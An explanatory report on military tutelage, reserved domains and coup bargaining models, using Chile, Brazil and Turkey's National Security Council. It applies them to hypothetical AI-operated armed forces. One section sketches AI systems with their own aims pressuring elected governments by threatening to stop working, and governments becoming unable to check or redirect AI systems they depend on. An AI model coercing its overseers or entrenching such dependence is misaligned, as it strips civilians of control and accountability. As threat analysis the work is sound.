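# Military tutelage and reserved domains as a template for gradual AI influence over government

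## What military tutelage is, and what it has to do with AI

Military tutelage is a system in which elected civilians hold office while the armed forces keep general oversight of them, a veto over particular policies, or both. In December 1989 Chile's president-elect, Patricio Aylwin, asked General Augusto Pinochet, the outgoing dictator, to resign as commander of the army. Pinochet refused. He was within the law, because the constitution his own government had enacted let him keep the post for eight years into the new democracy. Aylwin recalled two decades later that Pinochet had told him that nobody would defend Aylwin better than he would (Lowenthal and Bitar 2012, *Interview with President Patricio Aylwin*).

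Chile's experience was common. *Institutionalising Civilian Control of the Military in New Democracies* (Kuehn, 2016) reports that by 2010, in most of the new democracies of Asia, Africa and Latin America, civilians controlled only some policy matters or the government worked under the effective tutelage of the army. A group of new democracies, including Spain, Portugal, Poland, Hungary, Argentina and Uruguay, had brought their armed forces largely under civilian control.

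These cases show that an organisation with most of a country's weapons can steer policy for years without governing. They may therefore be a guide to militaries in which AI systems do most of the work, though none exist yet.

### Tutelary power and reserved domains

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (1990), in which the sociologist J. Samuel Valenzuela examined when a new democracy counts as consolidated. He did not think survival was enough, since elected governments may follow one another for years only because their leaders avoid challenging "actors whose power escapes democratic accountability". He therefore started from a minimal idea of democracy, in which the people who win national elections form the government, and looked for institutions that leave those winners without real power.

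One of these is tutelary power, a broad and ill-defined oversight of an elected government by people nobody elected. It has no set limits, unlike the oversight of courts and audit offices, which check governments for stated purposes such as compliance with the law or the prevention of corruption. European monarchs held tutelary power until cabinets became answerable only to parliament. In more recent transitions, armies have claimed it through a formal body, such as Portugal's Council of the Revolution in the 1970s, or through a constitutional clause that makes the armed forces "guarantors" of the constitution. The claim can also rest only on the officers' description of themselves as the permanent institution of the state, which understands the nation's interests better than passing governments do.

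A reserved domain is narrower, a specific policy area that elected officials want to control but cannot, because an unelected body threatens them if they try. The threat may be open or veiled, and the domain may be based in law or only on a tacit understanding. In Chile the main reserved domain was the military's own affairs, including its budget, promotions and doctrine.

Valenzuela extended both ideas beyond the military. He named monarchs, judges, senior civil servants and capitalists among those who might impose a reserved domain. To do so, they must have enough access to state power to make a threat of destabilisation credible, and they must not be accountable to voters.

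### Agreed or imposed

Every democracy keeps some decisions out of politicians' day-to-day control. Valenzuela's example was the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, which sets interest rates without instructions from the president or Congress. Some countries give minorities a protected say over matters that concern them, and some small European states leave parts of economic policy to bargaining with employers and unions. A list of the subjects a government does not control is therefore weak evidence of whether it is under tutelage.

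Valenzuela distinguishes policy insulation from reserved domains by how the limit came about. Policy insulation, which is compatible with democracy, is negotiated by political actors whom some part of the community recognises as its leaders or representatives. A reserved domain is imposed by people who face no elections and kept in place by a threat.

Chile's central bank and the US Federal Reserve illustrate the test. The departing Pinochet government set up an autonomous central bank and appointed its first board to long terms. On paper it resembled the Federal Reserve, but Valenzuela counted it among Chile's reserved domains because a dictatorship had created it as it left power. Even here the line is a little blurred, because the regime gave some of the board seats to people sympathetic to the opposition, which contemporaries saw as a major concession.

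Bargains struck under pressure are harder to classify. Outgoing rulers often hand over power only after they receive assurances, and the civilians who give those assurances may well call them an agreement. On Valenzuela's reasoning, a signature does not settle how to classify the bargain, because the elected side signed under the threat of a return to authoritarian rule. It is also hard to classify a government that never tries to change defence policy, since it may agree with its generals or fear them, and outsiders cannot tell which. Valenzuela therefore paid close attention to confrontations, because a quarrel over a budget or a trial reveals who has the power to decide.

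### The threat of a coup

Valenzuela argued that tutelary powers and reserved domains both depend in the end on the possibility of a coup, which he called the "linchpin" of the whole structure. Elected politicians have the most to lose if elections stop, so they have reason to give way while a coup remains thinkable. Each time they do, officers learn that the threat works. Civilians who share the army's preferences learn this too, and invoke the threat to win arguments they would lose in parliament. Where nobody believes a coup is possible, an officer who protests in public only endangers a career. Both arrangements might outlast the threat for a time, but Valenzuela thought they could not do so in the long run.

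Events in Chile a year after Aylwin's request fit this account well. In late 1990 a congressional commission was investigating payments that the army had made to Pinochet's son. *The Long Road to Civilian Supremacy over the Military* (Weeks 2000) relates that on 19 December the defence minister told Pinochet's envoy that the general must resign at once. That evening, sixteen days after a military revolt in neighbouring Argentina, Pinochet called every soldier in the country to barracks. The government had no warning and did not know what he intended. It negotiated without the defence minister or his ministry. The commission did not make Pinochet testify, and a senator from the governing coalition helped it word a report that cleared him of any knowledge of wrongdoing.

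Aylwin remembered the episode differently, telling Lowenthal and Bitar that the attempt failed because the other services did not join in and the country was already committed to democracy. Both accounts can be true, since the elected government survived and Pinochet kept his command and stayed out of the inquiry. The minister had demanded Pinochet's resignation despite his legal right to the post, and dropped the demand because of the troop movement.

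The veto had limits, however. Weeks notes that when the government postponed the air force's purchase of new aircraft in 1998, the air force commander was displeased but discussed the matter with the defence minister and accepted the decision.

### Five areas of decision

An army whose threats work does not need to stage a coup, so counting coups misses most of what tutelage does. Croissant, Kuehn and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism*, criticise much of the research on civil-military relations for focusing on coups. They propose measuring how civilians and officers divide the power to decide. Their scale runs from civilians making every political decision, including what to delegate to the army and when to take it back, to a military regime. Most of the interesting countries lie in between, and a country may be at different points in different policy areas.

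Wolf, one of the four people who devised the framework, explains its five fields in *China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, Civil-Military Relations and Democracy in Pakistan* (2016). The examples below come from Brazil. *Brazil's Stealth Military Intervention* (Akkoyunlu and Lima, 2021) applies the framework to that country from 2016 to 2020.

| Area | What it covers | Example from Brazil |
|---|---|---|
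| Elite recruitment | Who may hold political office, and how they get it | The army commander published a warning the day before the Supreme Court ruled on whether Lula, the leading presidential candidate, could stay out of prison during his appeals |
| Public policy | All fields outside security and defence, and above all the national budget | Officers took charge of ministries that had nothing to do with security |
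| Internal security | Public order, policing, counterinsurgency, domestic intelligence | The armed forces ran public security in the state of Rio de Janeiro for more than a year and a half |
| External defence | Security doctrine, deployments abroad, the conduct of war | A general became defence minister, the first soldier in the post since the creation of the ministry in 1999 |
| Military organisation | Size, equipment, training, promotions | The generals kept their control over officer education and promotions |

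Akkoyunlu and Lima conclude that the Brazilian military gained ground in the first four areas and kept its existing autonomy in the fifth, without breaking the law or removing a president. They call this pattern "stealth intervention". Their most striking evidence is the army commander's warning, which he later disclosed the high command had planned together. The court ruled against Lula by six votes to five, but it is impossible to know whether the warning changed a judge's vote.

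Brazil also suggests that military influence does not rest entirely on the threat of a coup. The generals repeatedly ruled one out in public, and they took over ministries and intelligence functions with the consent of two presidents, Michel Temer and Jair Bolsonaro, who needed their support. The political scientists Pion-Berlin and Acácio had argued in 2020 that most recent military activity in Latin America happened at the request of elected leaders and so did not threaten civilian control. Akkoyunlu and Lima reply that the Brazilian officers had a political programme of their own, but concede that a popular president with more regard for civilian control could push the army back. Whether a president could do so is decisive under the definition Kuehn uses, which holds that civilians are in control if they can take back the powers they have delegated and can oversee their use in the meantime.

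The political scientist Alfred Stepan developed an earlier measure in his 1988 book on Brazil and its neighbours. It catalogued military prerogatives, the rights and privileges that armed forces claim over their own affairs or wider policy. Stepan treated these separately from contestation, meaning open conflict between officers and the government. The distinction is useful because an army with many prerogatives may have little to quarrel about. The areas that Croissant and colleagues use build on his work but give more weight to the decisions civilians can still make.

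### Armed forces operated by AI

AI-operated forces are armed forces in which AI systems do most of the planning, analysis, support and weapons operation. None exists as of December 2026, so claims about how such forces would behave are inferences from the history of human armies, the behaviour of current AI systems, or published threat models, which are detailed accounts of how AI could cause harm.

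The central question is whether AI-operated forces would more plausibly acquire vetoes over particular policies or seize government outright. Military tutelage is a template for the first outcome, but AI systems may not share the motives behind it. Pinochet wanted to keep his post and to shield his family and his officers from investigation, and an elected government could grant him those things and still govern. An AI system might have no such goals, or might have goals that no reserved domain could satisfy. The answer also depends on who or what would hold the veto, and people often confuse three quite different cases.

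In one case, AI systems pursue aims of their own. They would then be in roughly the same position as the Chilean army, as an unelected body with its own interests and control over weapons. If a country could not defend itself without them, they might be able to pressure its government by threatening to stop working, without threatening an attack.

In another, people use AI systems to gain a veto. These people might be generals, officials or executives of a company that supplies the systems, and the systems would have no stake in the outcome. Valenzuela's definition covers this case, since he allowed for civil servants and capitalists. AI might make the threat more reliable. In 1990 Pinochet could confine the army to barracks, but the other services did not join in. A commander whose forces were mostly obedient machines would have fewer colleagues to persuade.

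The remaining case is unintended dependence. Suppose a defence ministry hands its logistics and war planning to AI systems because they do the work better, and over the years the staff who could do it by hand retire. A new government then orders a change of strategy, but nobody can carry it out or even check the systems' assessment that it is unworkable. The area has become a de facto reserved area, which the government formally controls but cannot redirect in practice because it depends on AI systems it cannot replace or check. It does not meet Valenzuela's test for a reserved domain, since nobody has threatened anyone, but civilian control has still failed by Kuehn's definition because the government can no longer take back what it delegated. This dependence could also lead to a deliberate veto, if whoever controlled the systems noticed how much the government would concede to keep them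 running.

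## Why an army may prefer a veto to holding office

An army that can frighten a government into dropping an inquiry could often remove that government instead, and some armies do. *Military Rule*, a research review by Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), reports that soldiers still ruled a sizeable minority of the world's countries in the first decade of this century. Armies that settle for a veto usually do so because holding office has serious drawbacks and civilians can give officers much of what they want without it. Civilians may later take back what they gave, so the arrangement lasts only while officers expect civilians to honour it.

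### What governing costs an army

Officers value the unity of the armed forces because a divided force fights badly. Governing threatens that unity by drawing officers into political quarrels. The political scientist Eric Nordlinger argued in 1977 that fear of a split deters some coups and leads some juntas to negotiate a return to barracks.

Within months of the 1973 coup in Chile, officers were divided over how to carry out repression. Some regional commanders killed civilians they took for leftists, while others kept to the old legal rules and treated prisoners humanely. According to Geddes and colleagues, the junta moved repression to a specialised security service, partly because the disagreement threatened the unity of the officer corps.

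Military regimes do not last as long as democracies or other kinds of dictatorship, and their leaders lose power more often, mostly to other officers. Geddes and colleagues define a military regime as government by a group of senior officers who can restrain their leader, which excludes rule by a strongman such as Idi Amin in Uganda, who had no need to consult anyone. Groups of officers often negotiate their exit from power when the economy fails or the public turns on them. Strongmen have more reason to fear prison, exile or assassination, and tend to hold on until somebody forces them out. A general who has already become a dictator may therefore not share the officer corps' preference for a veto.

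Soldiers in office also take the blame for the economy. Writing in the 1970s, Samuel Finer and Morris Janowitz doubted that officers could run a modern economy or settle disputes among the groups a stable government needs. Finer stressed that they would depend on the existing civil service. *Armed Forces in Power and in Business* (Diwan 2020) makes a similar point with game theory. Civilian rulers can enlarge the economy by cooperating with private business, while armies can offer business little except force. Diwan writes that armed forces in many countries "may rule, but they rarely govern", because an army may do better by taking a share of what civilians produce than by running the country itself.

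Diwan notes that private investment in Egypt fell to 6 percent of national income as the army expanded its businesses after the 2013 coup. This is weak evidence about military rule in particular, because Diwan also blames a lack of private investment and growth for the fall of the earlier civilian autocracies.

The older writers underrated soldiers' ability to organize civilian support. About 60 percent of dictators who seized power by force went on to found a civilian party or ally with an existing one. Where military leaders created a party, their regimes lasted three times as long on average. But a party also frees the leader from depending on other officers, so an officer corps that gains civilian support this way may lose control of the government to a strongman.

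In *Ruling But Not Governing* (2007), Steven Cook studied armies that had moved into the background in Egypt, Algeria and, until recently, Turkey. Cook argues that institutions left over from military domination protect these political systems more than troops do, and that officers have an interest in maintaining a façade of democracy, with elections, several parties and a relatively free press. An opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn makes the same case and says these institutions include powerful presidencies, weak legislatures, security courts outside the constitution and emergency laws. The arrangement spares officers the daily problems of government, which had damaged Argentina's junta in the early 1980s, and partly meets the public's demand for participation.

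The risk of leaving office to elected civilians is that the opposition may take the elections seriously. After the Muslim Brotherhood won a fifth of the seats in Egypt's People's Assembly in 2005, the regime postponed local elections and arrested many of the Brotherhood's members.

Cook's thesis explains why officers like some distance from office, but of the three countries, only Turkey offers much evidence about armies that face freely elected governments. Egypt and Algeria were not democracies, and Egypt's president at the time, Hosni Mubarak, was an air force officer.

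How much an army gives up by staying out of office also depends on what it wants. Nordlinger thought the army's own interests played at least some part in the great majority of coups. Officers want better pay and fair promotions, and they resent party militias and political interference in the chain of command. An army with such aims can get most of what it wants from a veto over defence matters and leave the rest of government to civilians.

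### An illustrative no-coup condition

A single inequality can express most of these considerations. It is this report's own illustration and is far simpler than the published models. It treats the army as one actor that chooses once between attempting a coup and settling for reserved domains.

Let p be the chance that a coup succeeds, V the value to the army of governing, and C the cost of failure, such as prison and purges. A coup is then worth pV − (1 − p)C on average. Let d be the value of the reserved domains and q the chance that civilians later withdraw them and leave the army with nothing. Staying out is worth (1 − q)d, so the army stays out if

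(1 − q)d ≥ pV − (1 − p)C

Suppose p is 0.6, V is 100 and C is 80. The expected value of a coup is then 60 − 32 = 28. If civilians are certain not to withdraw the army's reserved domains, domains worth 28 are enough to prevent a coup, even though governing is worth more than three times as much. If there is a 50% chance that civilians will withdraw them (q = 0.5), the domains must be worth 56. If q is above 0.72, even domains worth as much as governing would not prevent a coup.

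The burdens of office reduce V. If quarrels among officers and blame for the economy lower it from 100 to 70, the expected value of a coup falls to 10, and much smaller concessions are enough to keep the army out of office. With V and C at their original values, a coup has a negative expected value if its chance of success, p, is below about 0.44, so the army stays out even without concessions.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real army, and they could be very different for AI-operated forces. The inequality is useful mainly because it separates the size of a concession from its safety. Officers have good reason to press for constitutional clauses or guaranteed budgets that lower q, even when these give them nothing new.

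### Why a new democracy may fail to buy the army off

A government that is weak now but expects to be strong later is likely to withdraw its concessions. It faces a commitment problem because it cannot credibly promise to honour them once it no longer has to. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) showed in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* how this problem can cause a coup that leaves both soldiers and citizens worse off than a reliable bargain would.

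The model has a rich elite, a poorer majority of citizens, and soldiers recruited from that majority. The country begins as an oligarchy run by the elite, with no army. If the citizens governed, they would tax everyone to pay for public services that the rich do not use. The elite may therefore want an army to repress the citizens, which is the army's only function in the basic version of the model.

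In each period the group in power sets taxes and soldiers' pay and, where it can, decides whether to keep an army. The commander then decides whether to attempt a coup. Soldiers who attempt one lose that period's pay. A successful coup creates a permanent military dictatorship, while a failed one leads to a secure democracy. If there is no coup but repression fails, the country becomes a transitional democracy, in which the citizens govern but cannot disband the elite's army until the next period.

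The elite have three possible strategies:

- build no army and let democracy come
- build an army and pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal
- build an army, pay it nothing extra and risk a coup

In the basic model, the elite never risk a coup by keeping an army without paying enough to secure its loyalty. A coup attempt damages the economy, and the elite lose power whether it succeeds or fails, so they would do better to accept democracy at once. They build an army only if it is effective enough at repression to justify the cost of its loyalty. In an extended version, where the danger of a coup arises only in some periods, the elite sometimes take that risk.

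The pay that keeps soldiers loyal is an efficiency wage, meaning pay high enough that a worker does not want to risk losing the job. It has to match what soldiers could expect to gain from a coup. An oligarchy can spread the payments over time because it will continue to need its army, but a transitional democracy must pay the full amount within a year, since everyone knows that it will then disband the army.

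As an invented example, suppose each soldier would get 15 a year under military rule and 5 a year as a civilian in a democracy. A coup has an even chance of success, and people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. Under the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues, an oligarchy can keep its soldiers loyal by paying each of them 9 a year, but a transitional democracy would have to pay each of them 45 at once. It can pay at most 15, because soldiers in a military dictatorship already take everything that taxes can raise, so the soldiers attempt a coup.

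In general, the one-off payment must be at least βγ(w − a)/(1 − β), where β is the weight people put on next year's income, γ is the chance that a coup succeeds, w is a soldier's income under military rule and a is the same person's income as a civilian. The democracy can afford this payment only if it does not exceed w. With the numbers above, that requires γ to be at most about one in six.

A reliable promise of a permanent 9 a year would also satisfy these soldiers, and the democracy could afford it. But they do not believe such a promise, because a democracy in this model has no use for an army of repression. The problem is worse in unequal countries, where soldiers would be poorer as civilians, and in countries rich in oil or minerals, where whoever governs can take more. A foreign threat reduces the problem, because a democracy that needs its army for defence will not disband it soon,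 so soldiers have more reason to trust its promises about pay.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) objects that no government can disband an army overnight, and that while the army exists it can still stage a coup, which gives the government a reason to keep paying it. This is a fair criticism of the basic model, in which reform happens all at once. But the problem remains, because a government can reduce an army gradually. Egypt's President Mohamed Morsi cut the army's share of public spending from 6 to 4.3 percent before the army deposed him.

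The model also makes a coup look more attractive than it is, because it treats military dictatorship as permanent when actual military regimes are short-lived. Civilians in the model can offer the army only money, not reserved domains, so the model has to be extended to cover military tutelage. A legal right over its own budget, or a seat in a body that can block reform, would help an army stop civilians from breaking their promises. Reserved domains may therefore solve part of the commitment problem that pay alone leaves unsolved.

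Egypt's generals sought this kind of protection after Mubarak fell in 2011. They proposed constitutional principles under which their own council would control the military budget and approve any law concerning the armed forces. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik, 2012) suggests why they might have worried. An army that sides with a democratic uprising may keep its privileges for a time, but a democracy needs soldiers less to suppress internal opposition and may eventually see little reason to pay for them.

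### The force of last resort

Milan Svolik explains military influence by rulers' need for the army when they face mass protest. In most dictatorships the police and specialised security agencies handle everyday repression, but only the army has the people, equipment and training to put down tens of thousands of protesters. Rulers who equip the army to do this also equip it to remove them, and officers can use this position to demand more autonomy and a say in policy.

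*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) models the resulting bargain between a government and its army as a game. If the danger of mass opposition is small, the government can keep the army out of repression and under control. If the danger is very great, the government has to grant whatever the army asks. Between these extremes, the two sides engage in brinkmanship, in which the army threatens to intervene and the government defies some of its demands to test whether the threat is real. Neither side wants an open intervention, but one of them may push too far, so the model implies that intervention is most likely when the danger of mass opposition is moderate.

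Svolik tested this with original data on many cases of military intervention, and the data supported it. Such tests must use a substitute measure because nobody can directly observe how much danger a government faces from an uprising that has not happened.

Svolik uses "military tutelage" only for the extreme case in which the government concedes everything. His example is Cuba in 1936. The army had become indispensable for suppressing disorder. President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised its budget and vetoed a bill that gave it a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, then asked Congress to impeach him. Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused, and the next president did not challenge the army.

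Leon (2009), in *Soldiers or Bureaucrats?*, found a similar pattern with the risk of war in place of the risk of revolt. In Leon's model, an elected or unelected politician assigns a general either to defence or to civilian policy. A general who controls policy doesn't need to stage a coup, but neglects the army and loses wars. When war is unlikely, the politician accepts this, and the general gains influence without holding office. When war is very likely, the general would rather concentrate on fighting. Coups are most common when the risk of war is between these levels, because the politician needs the general to work on defence but the general still wants to make policy.

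Leon tested the prediction by comparing the share of years each country spent at war between 1965 and 1999 with the share in which it had coups. A second test used five-year intervals and controlled for lasting differences between countries. In both tests, coups were least common where war was rare or very frequent. Past wars are only a rough guide to how likely officers thought war was at the time.

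Svolik expects the army to have the most influence without office when the threat is greatest, while Leon expects this when the threat is smallest. They differ partly because they assume the general wants different things. Leon's general wants to win wars and cannot do so while running civilian policy, whereas in Svolik's account suppressing the opposition gives the army its bargaining power.

### Threats that keep an army loyal

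Svolik's argument seems to imply that a government in grave danger is at the mercy of its army. But McMahon and Slantchev point out that the danger outlasts the government. Officers who seize power must face the same enemy, and if they lose to it, they lose everything they gained.

In the model, a ruler appoints a general and decides how strong an army to provide. The general chooses whether to attempt a coup. Whoever is in power afterwards faces a foreign or domestic threat from outside the government.

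A larger outside threat can keep a general loyal. In one example, the army is four times as strong as the ruler's guards, so a coup has an 80 percent chance of success. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, the existing order is worth 0.25, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.30. (McMahon and Slantchev use these last two values in their plots.) If the outside enemy is a quarter as strong as the army, whoever commands the army has an 80 percent chance of surviving. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34 and loyalty is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, so the general rebels. If the enemy is as strong as the army, the chance of survival falls to 50 percent. A coup is then worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so the general stays loyal.

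A better position under the existing government can also keep the general loyal. Against the weaker enemy, the general would have stayed loyal if the existing order had been worth 0.43 instead of 0.25. A reserved domain could provide that extra value, although McMahon and Slantchev do not discuss one.

In this model, coups never occur if the ruler knows how serious the threat is, because the ruler can always cut the army's resources until a coup isn't worthwhile. Coups occur when officers know more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the enemy creates a powerful army that has little to fear from anyone else. McMahon and Slantchev note that other researchers have found coups to be rarer during wars and international crises, when the danger is plainer to everyone. They acknowledge that this finding fits other explanations as well as their own, and that disagreement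 about a threat is hard to measure.

Svolik's account and McMahon and Slantchev's can both explain why coups are rare when a threat is grave, but they describe opposite distributions of power. In Svolik's account, the army has no need of a coup because the government already obeys it. In McMahon and Slantchev's, the army leaves the government alone because it does not want to inherit the war. To tell which account is right, one would have to look at what the army gets its way on, not at how often coups occur. The removal of Gómez supports Svolik. McMahon and Slantchev cite Saddam Hussein, who could relax his restrictions on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran because the army was fighting for the survival of the state.

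### Choosing a weaker army

Governments can also avoid the bargain by keeping the army too weak to demand one. Besley and Robinson's *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (2010) examines governments that know, when they decide how strong an army to build, that it may later stage a coup. In McMahon and Slantchev's summary, a ruler in a country with serious conflict over public spending cannot promise soldiers enough pay to keep a full-sized army loyal, so the ruler chooses a smaller one. This prevents a coup but leaves the country less well defended. McMahon and Slantchev object that this cannot explain why coups happen, because none occur in Besley and Robinson's model. In their own model, rulers sometimes weaken the army even when their promises are reliable, because a moderate threat requires a strong force but is not severe enough to guarantee its loyalty.

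Tunisia's rulers took this course for decades. Presidents Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept the army small and poorly equipped, controlled promotions themselves and barred soldiers from joining the ruling party. When members of the armed forces tried to take part in the party's 1979 congress, Bourguiba refused to attend and dismissed the defence minister. The policy left Ben Ali dependent on the police. When protests overwhelmed the police in the uprising that began in 2010, the army's chief of staff defied an order to help them, and Ben Ali fled the country in January 2011.

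Costa Rica went further and disbanded its army in 1949. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that this did much to stabilise its democracy. They also observe that land and income were more equally distributed there than in neighbouring countries, which gave the elite less reason to want a large army and may also have helped democracy directly. Disbanding the army was easier because a short civil war had just decimated it. A new democracy that inherits an intact army cannot disband it so easily and may have to make concessions to it in the meantime.

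## Turkey's National Security Council as a channel for military vetoes, 1961 to 1997

Turkish officers overthrew the elected Democrat Party government in May 1960 and returned power to civilians the next year. Before doing so, they gave the army a permanent place in civilian politics through the National Security Council, where commanders sat with the president, the prime minister and senior ministers. The commanders used their seats to influence policy far outside military affairs.

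### Advice from the commanders

Turkey had a defence council from 1949, but governments ignored it. *A history of the national security state in Turkey* (Sarlak, 2020) reports that the prime minister attended only one of its meetings before the coup. The law professors who drafted a new constitution for the junta proposed a successor that would include the commanders of the army, navy and air force. A subcommittee of the constituent assembly objected. It wanted the chief of the general staff to be the only soldier on the council, because a larger military group might turn an advisory body into one that decided defence policy itself.

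Officers in the assembly replied that the chief would stand alone in a vote. They also wanted the council to take decisions and to deal with national security instead of national defence. They lost the argument in the lower house, then persuaded the junta, which formed the upper house, to rewrite the article.

Under the 1961 constitution the council could still only advise the cabinet, but its new name covered a much wider range of subjects. Turhan Feyzioğlu, the assembly's president, said it would discuss health, trade, industry, agriculture and transport. Haydar Tunçkanat, a member of the junta, later described the council as a preventive measure. He thought elected parties might corrupt the new order and provoke another coup, and the council would let officers warn them in time.

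### The memorandum of 12 March 1971

The council did not prevent the next intervention. On 12 March 1971 the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the army, navy and air force issued a memorandum, an ultimatum that makes a government change policy or resign without a formal takeover. They addressed it to the president and the heads of the two chambers of parliament, and Turkish radio broadcast it at one o'clock that afternoon.

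In the text, the armed forces blamed parliament and the government for anarchy and economic unrest. They called for a "strong and credible Government" to end the disorder and carry out the reforms envisaged in the constitution. If this did not happen quickly, they said they would take over the administration of the state, citing their legal duty to protect the republic. They had done so only eleven years earlier, so the threat was easy to believe.

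Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel resigned. His party had won about 46 percent of the vote, according to Daily Sabah. He told its deputies that the cabinet had resigned to preserve some chance of healing the wound to democracy. Parliament stayed open, and on 7 April it approved the programme of a new government under Nihat Erim, whom the commanders also accepted.

The International Commission of Jurists' *The Rule of Law in Turkey and the European Convention on Human Rights* (1973) concluded that the threat had no legal basis. The council was advisory, and the memorandum had not come from it. Sarlak, by contrast, writes that the commanders signed as the National Security Council. The parliamentary minutes cited by Keskin (2022) list each signatory as both a commander and a council member, which explains the difference. The four men used their council titles, but the president and ministers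 who sat on the council with them did not sign.

The commanders made their most specific demand in a covering letter to the president, not in the text that the public heard. They asked for changes to the constitution's articles on fundamental rights. Erim later told a French television reporter that any pressure on him from the high command concerned only these amendments and new laws. Parliament passed the amendments in September 1971. The original constitution had forbidden any law to infringe the essence of a right, even for national security. The new version listed national security among the grounds for restricting rights.

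The commanders had their own reasons to stop short of a coup, because their army was divided. Esen (2020) argues that Turkish officers belonged to opposing ideological factions throughout the Cold War. Daily Sabah (2016) reports that a group around a retired general had planned a left-wing coup for 9 March to set up a one-party state. Two of the four men who signed the memorandum three days later, the army and air force commanders, had been involved in the plot and withdrew when they learned that the general staff knew of it. If the high command had taken power, it would have had to decide what kind of regime these factions were to serve. By issuing a memorandum instead, it left that decision to Erim and parliament.

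### What the 1982 constitution added

The armed forces took power again in September 1980, and their constitution of 1982 made the council stronger. It had ten members:

- **Civilians:** the president as chairman, the prime minister, and the ministers of defence, the interior and foreign affairs
- **Officers:** the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the army, navy, air force and gendarmerie, a military force that polices the countryside

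Kenan Evren, the general who had led the coup, was the first president under this constitution, so the military in effect began with six of the ten seats.

The president set the agenda, taking account of proposals from the prime minister and the chief of the general staff, so a general had the same formal right as the head of government to propose a subject. The cabinet had to give "priority consideration" to the council's decisions on measures it thought necessary for the state's existence, the unity of the country or the peace of society. Sarlak reads this as making the decisions binding. The wording only requires ministers to consider such decisions first, and this difference was central to the 1997 dispute.

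Law No. 2945, which the military government passed in November 1983, defined national security so broadly that it is hard to think of a public policy it would exclude. The definition covered protecting the constitutional order and all of the state's international interests, including "political, social, cultural, and economic interests", against every kind of external and internal threat.

Other laws applied national security policy to ordinary administration. The decrees that organised the ministries made each minister, including the education minister, responsible for running services in line with that policy. The heads of the weather service and the national lottery had the same duty. A 1983 law required the state broadcaster to comply with national security policy. A 1994 law extended a similar requirement to private stations, and the council's secretariat gained the right to appoint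 a member of the board that supervised them.

Through its secretariat, the council could act between its monthly meetings. The secretariat formally answered to the prime minister, but its head was a full general or admiral. The writer Ali Bayramoğlu found that in 1999 all 116 heads, deputies and advisers in its four main departments were serving or former members of the armed forces. The secretariat could demand documents from any ministry, and it monitored whether ministries carried out cabinet decisions based on the council's advice. A secret 1984 regulation also let it plan psychological operations aimed at the public and prepare the National Security Policy Document, a classified statement of threats and priorities. In November 1997 Prime Minister Mesut Yılmaz said that this document bound every ministry and that any law in conflict with it had to be removed.

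In Valenzuela's terms, the council's power was tutelary more than a reserved domain, because it was not limited to a particular subject. Its effect on particular decisions is hard to measure, since the council met in secret. Cizre (2004), in *Problems of democratic governance of civil-military relations in Turkey*, suggests that the civilian members spoke less than the officers to avoid antagonising them, though no rule required their silence. If ministers censored themselves, even public minutes would show little of their disagreement.

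### The road to 28 February 1997

An open confrontation followed the 1995 election, in which the Islamist Welfare Party, led by Necmettin Erbakan, finished first with 21.4 percent of the vote. Senior officers urged the two secular centre-right parties to govern together to keep Welfare out of power. The parties formed a coalition in March 1996, but it collapsed within months. In June, Erbakan became prime minister with the support of one of the two parties, Tansu Çiller's True Path Party.

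Erbakan gave way to the army on several matters. He signed a military agreement with Israel that his supporters opposed, and he approved the dismissal of soldiers whom the army suspected of Islamist ties. In January 1997 his government put the council's secretariat in charge of a new crisis management centre and let its staff inspect how ministries implemented the council's decisions.

The army's complaint was about society and the civil service. Gunay (2001) notes in *Implementing the 'February 28' Recommendations* that Erbakan had almost no chance of legislating an Islamic programme. But secular Turks believed he was filling the bureaucracy with party sympathisers, and they were alarmed when he gave a Ramadan dinner for the leaders of Sufi orders. These religious brotherhoods had been illegal since the 1920s, though the state had come to tolerate them.

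In Sarlak's account, the commanders then briefed the president on the Islamist threat at their own headquarters on 17 January. The president was Demirel, whom the 1971 memorandum had driven from office. Between 22 and 24 January, top generals met at a naval base and decided to give the government an official warning within legal limits. At the council's meeting on 27 January, they asked to put the subject on the next month's agenda, and Demirel agreed.

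On 4 February 1997 tanks drove through Sincan, a conservative suburb of Ankara. Five days earlier its Welfare Party mayor had held a "Jerusalem Night" at which actors called for Islamic law and the Iranian ambassador was a guest. The army said the tanks were on their way to an exercise. On 21 February General Çevik Bir, the deputy chief of the general staff, told an audience in Washington that the army had used the tanks to fine-tune Turkey's democracy.

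### The meeting and the dispute over its result

All ten members attended the meeting of 28 February, five civilians and five officers, together with the general who ran the secretariat. It lasted nine and a half hours. The commanders presented a report on Islamist movements and then a list of eighteen measures, which the office of the chief of the general staff had drafted after the council's December meeting. The measures included:

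- eight years of uninterrupted secular schooling for every child
- state control of Koran courses, religious dormitories and mosques
- control of media hostile to the armed forces
- the removal of Islamists from the civil service, universities and courts
- limits on gun licences and on private bodyguards

The council recorded its assessment of the threat as unanimous. Its Decision 406 stated that the cabinet "should be informed that it should take the measures". The secretariat was to report regularly on which measures became cabinet decisions and which did not. The text therefore allowed for ministers declining some of the measures, but ensured that the commanders would know if they did.

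Erbakan and the military leaders disagreed about whether the measures were binding. The official statement called them "measures", the Turkish press called them "decisions", and most English accounts call them "recommendations". Erbakan at first refused to sign, saying that parliament, not the council, made policy. Çiller told him that pressure from the army and the media left no choice, and promised to take the list to parliament for debate. He then signed, but still insisted that the measures needed parliament's approval. The military leaders maintained that the government was obliged to carry them out.

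The debate never took place. Çiller faced growing unrest among her own deputies, and the speaker of parliament objected that a debate might lead to a military government. The constitution supported Erbakan's reading, but he lacked a majority willing to test it.

### From the meeting to the resignation

The commanders spent the spring recruiting what they called the "unarmed forces", briefing journalists, academics, business leaders and trade unionists on the Islamist threat. The main union confederations, the employers' confederation and the chambers of commerce condemned anti-secular activity and called on the government to resign. The general staff barred about a hundred companies from military contracts, saying they financed Islamists.

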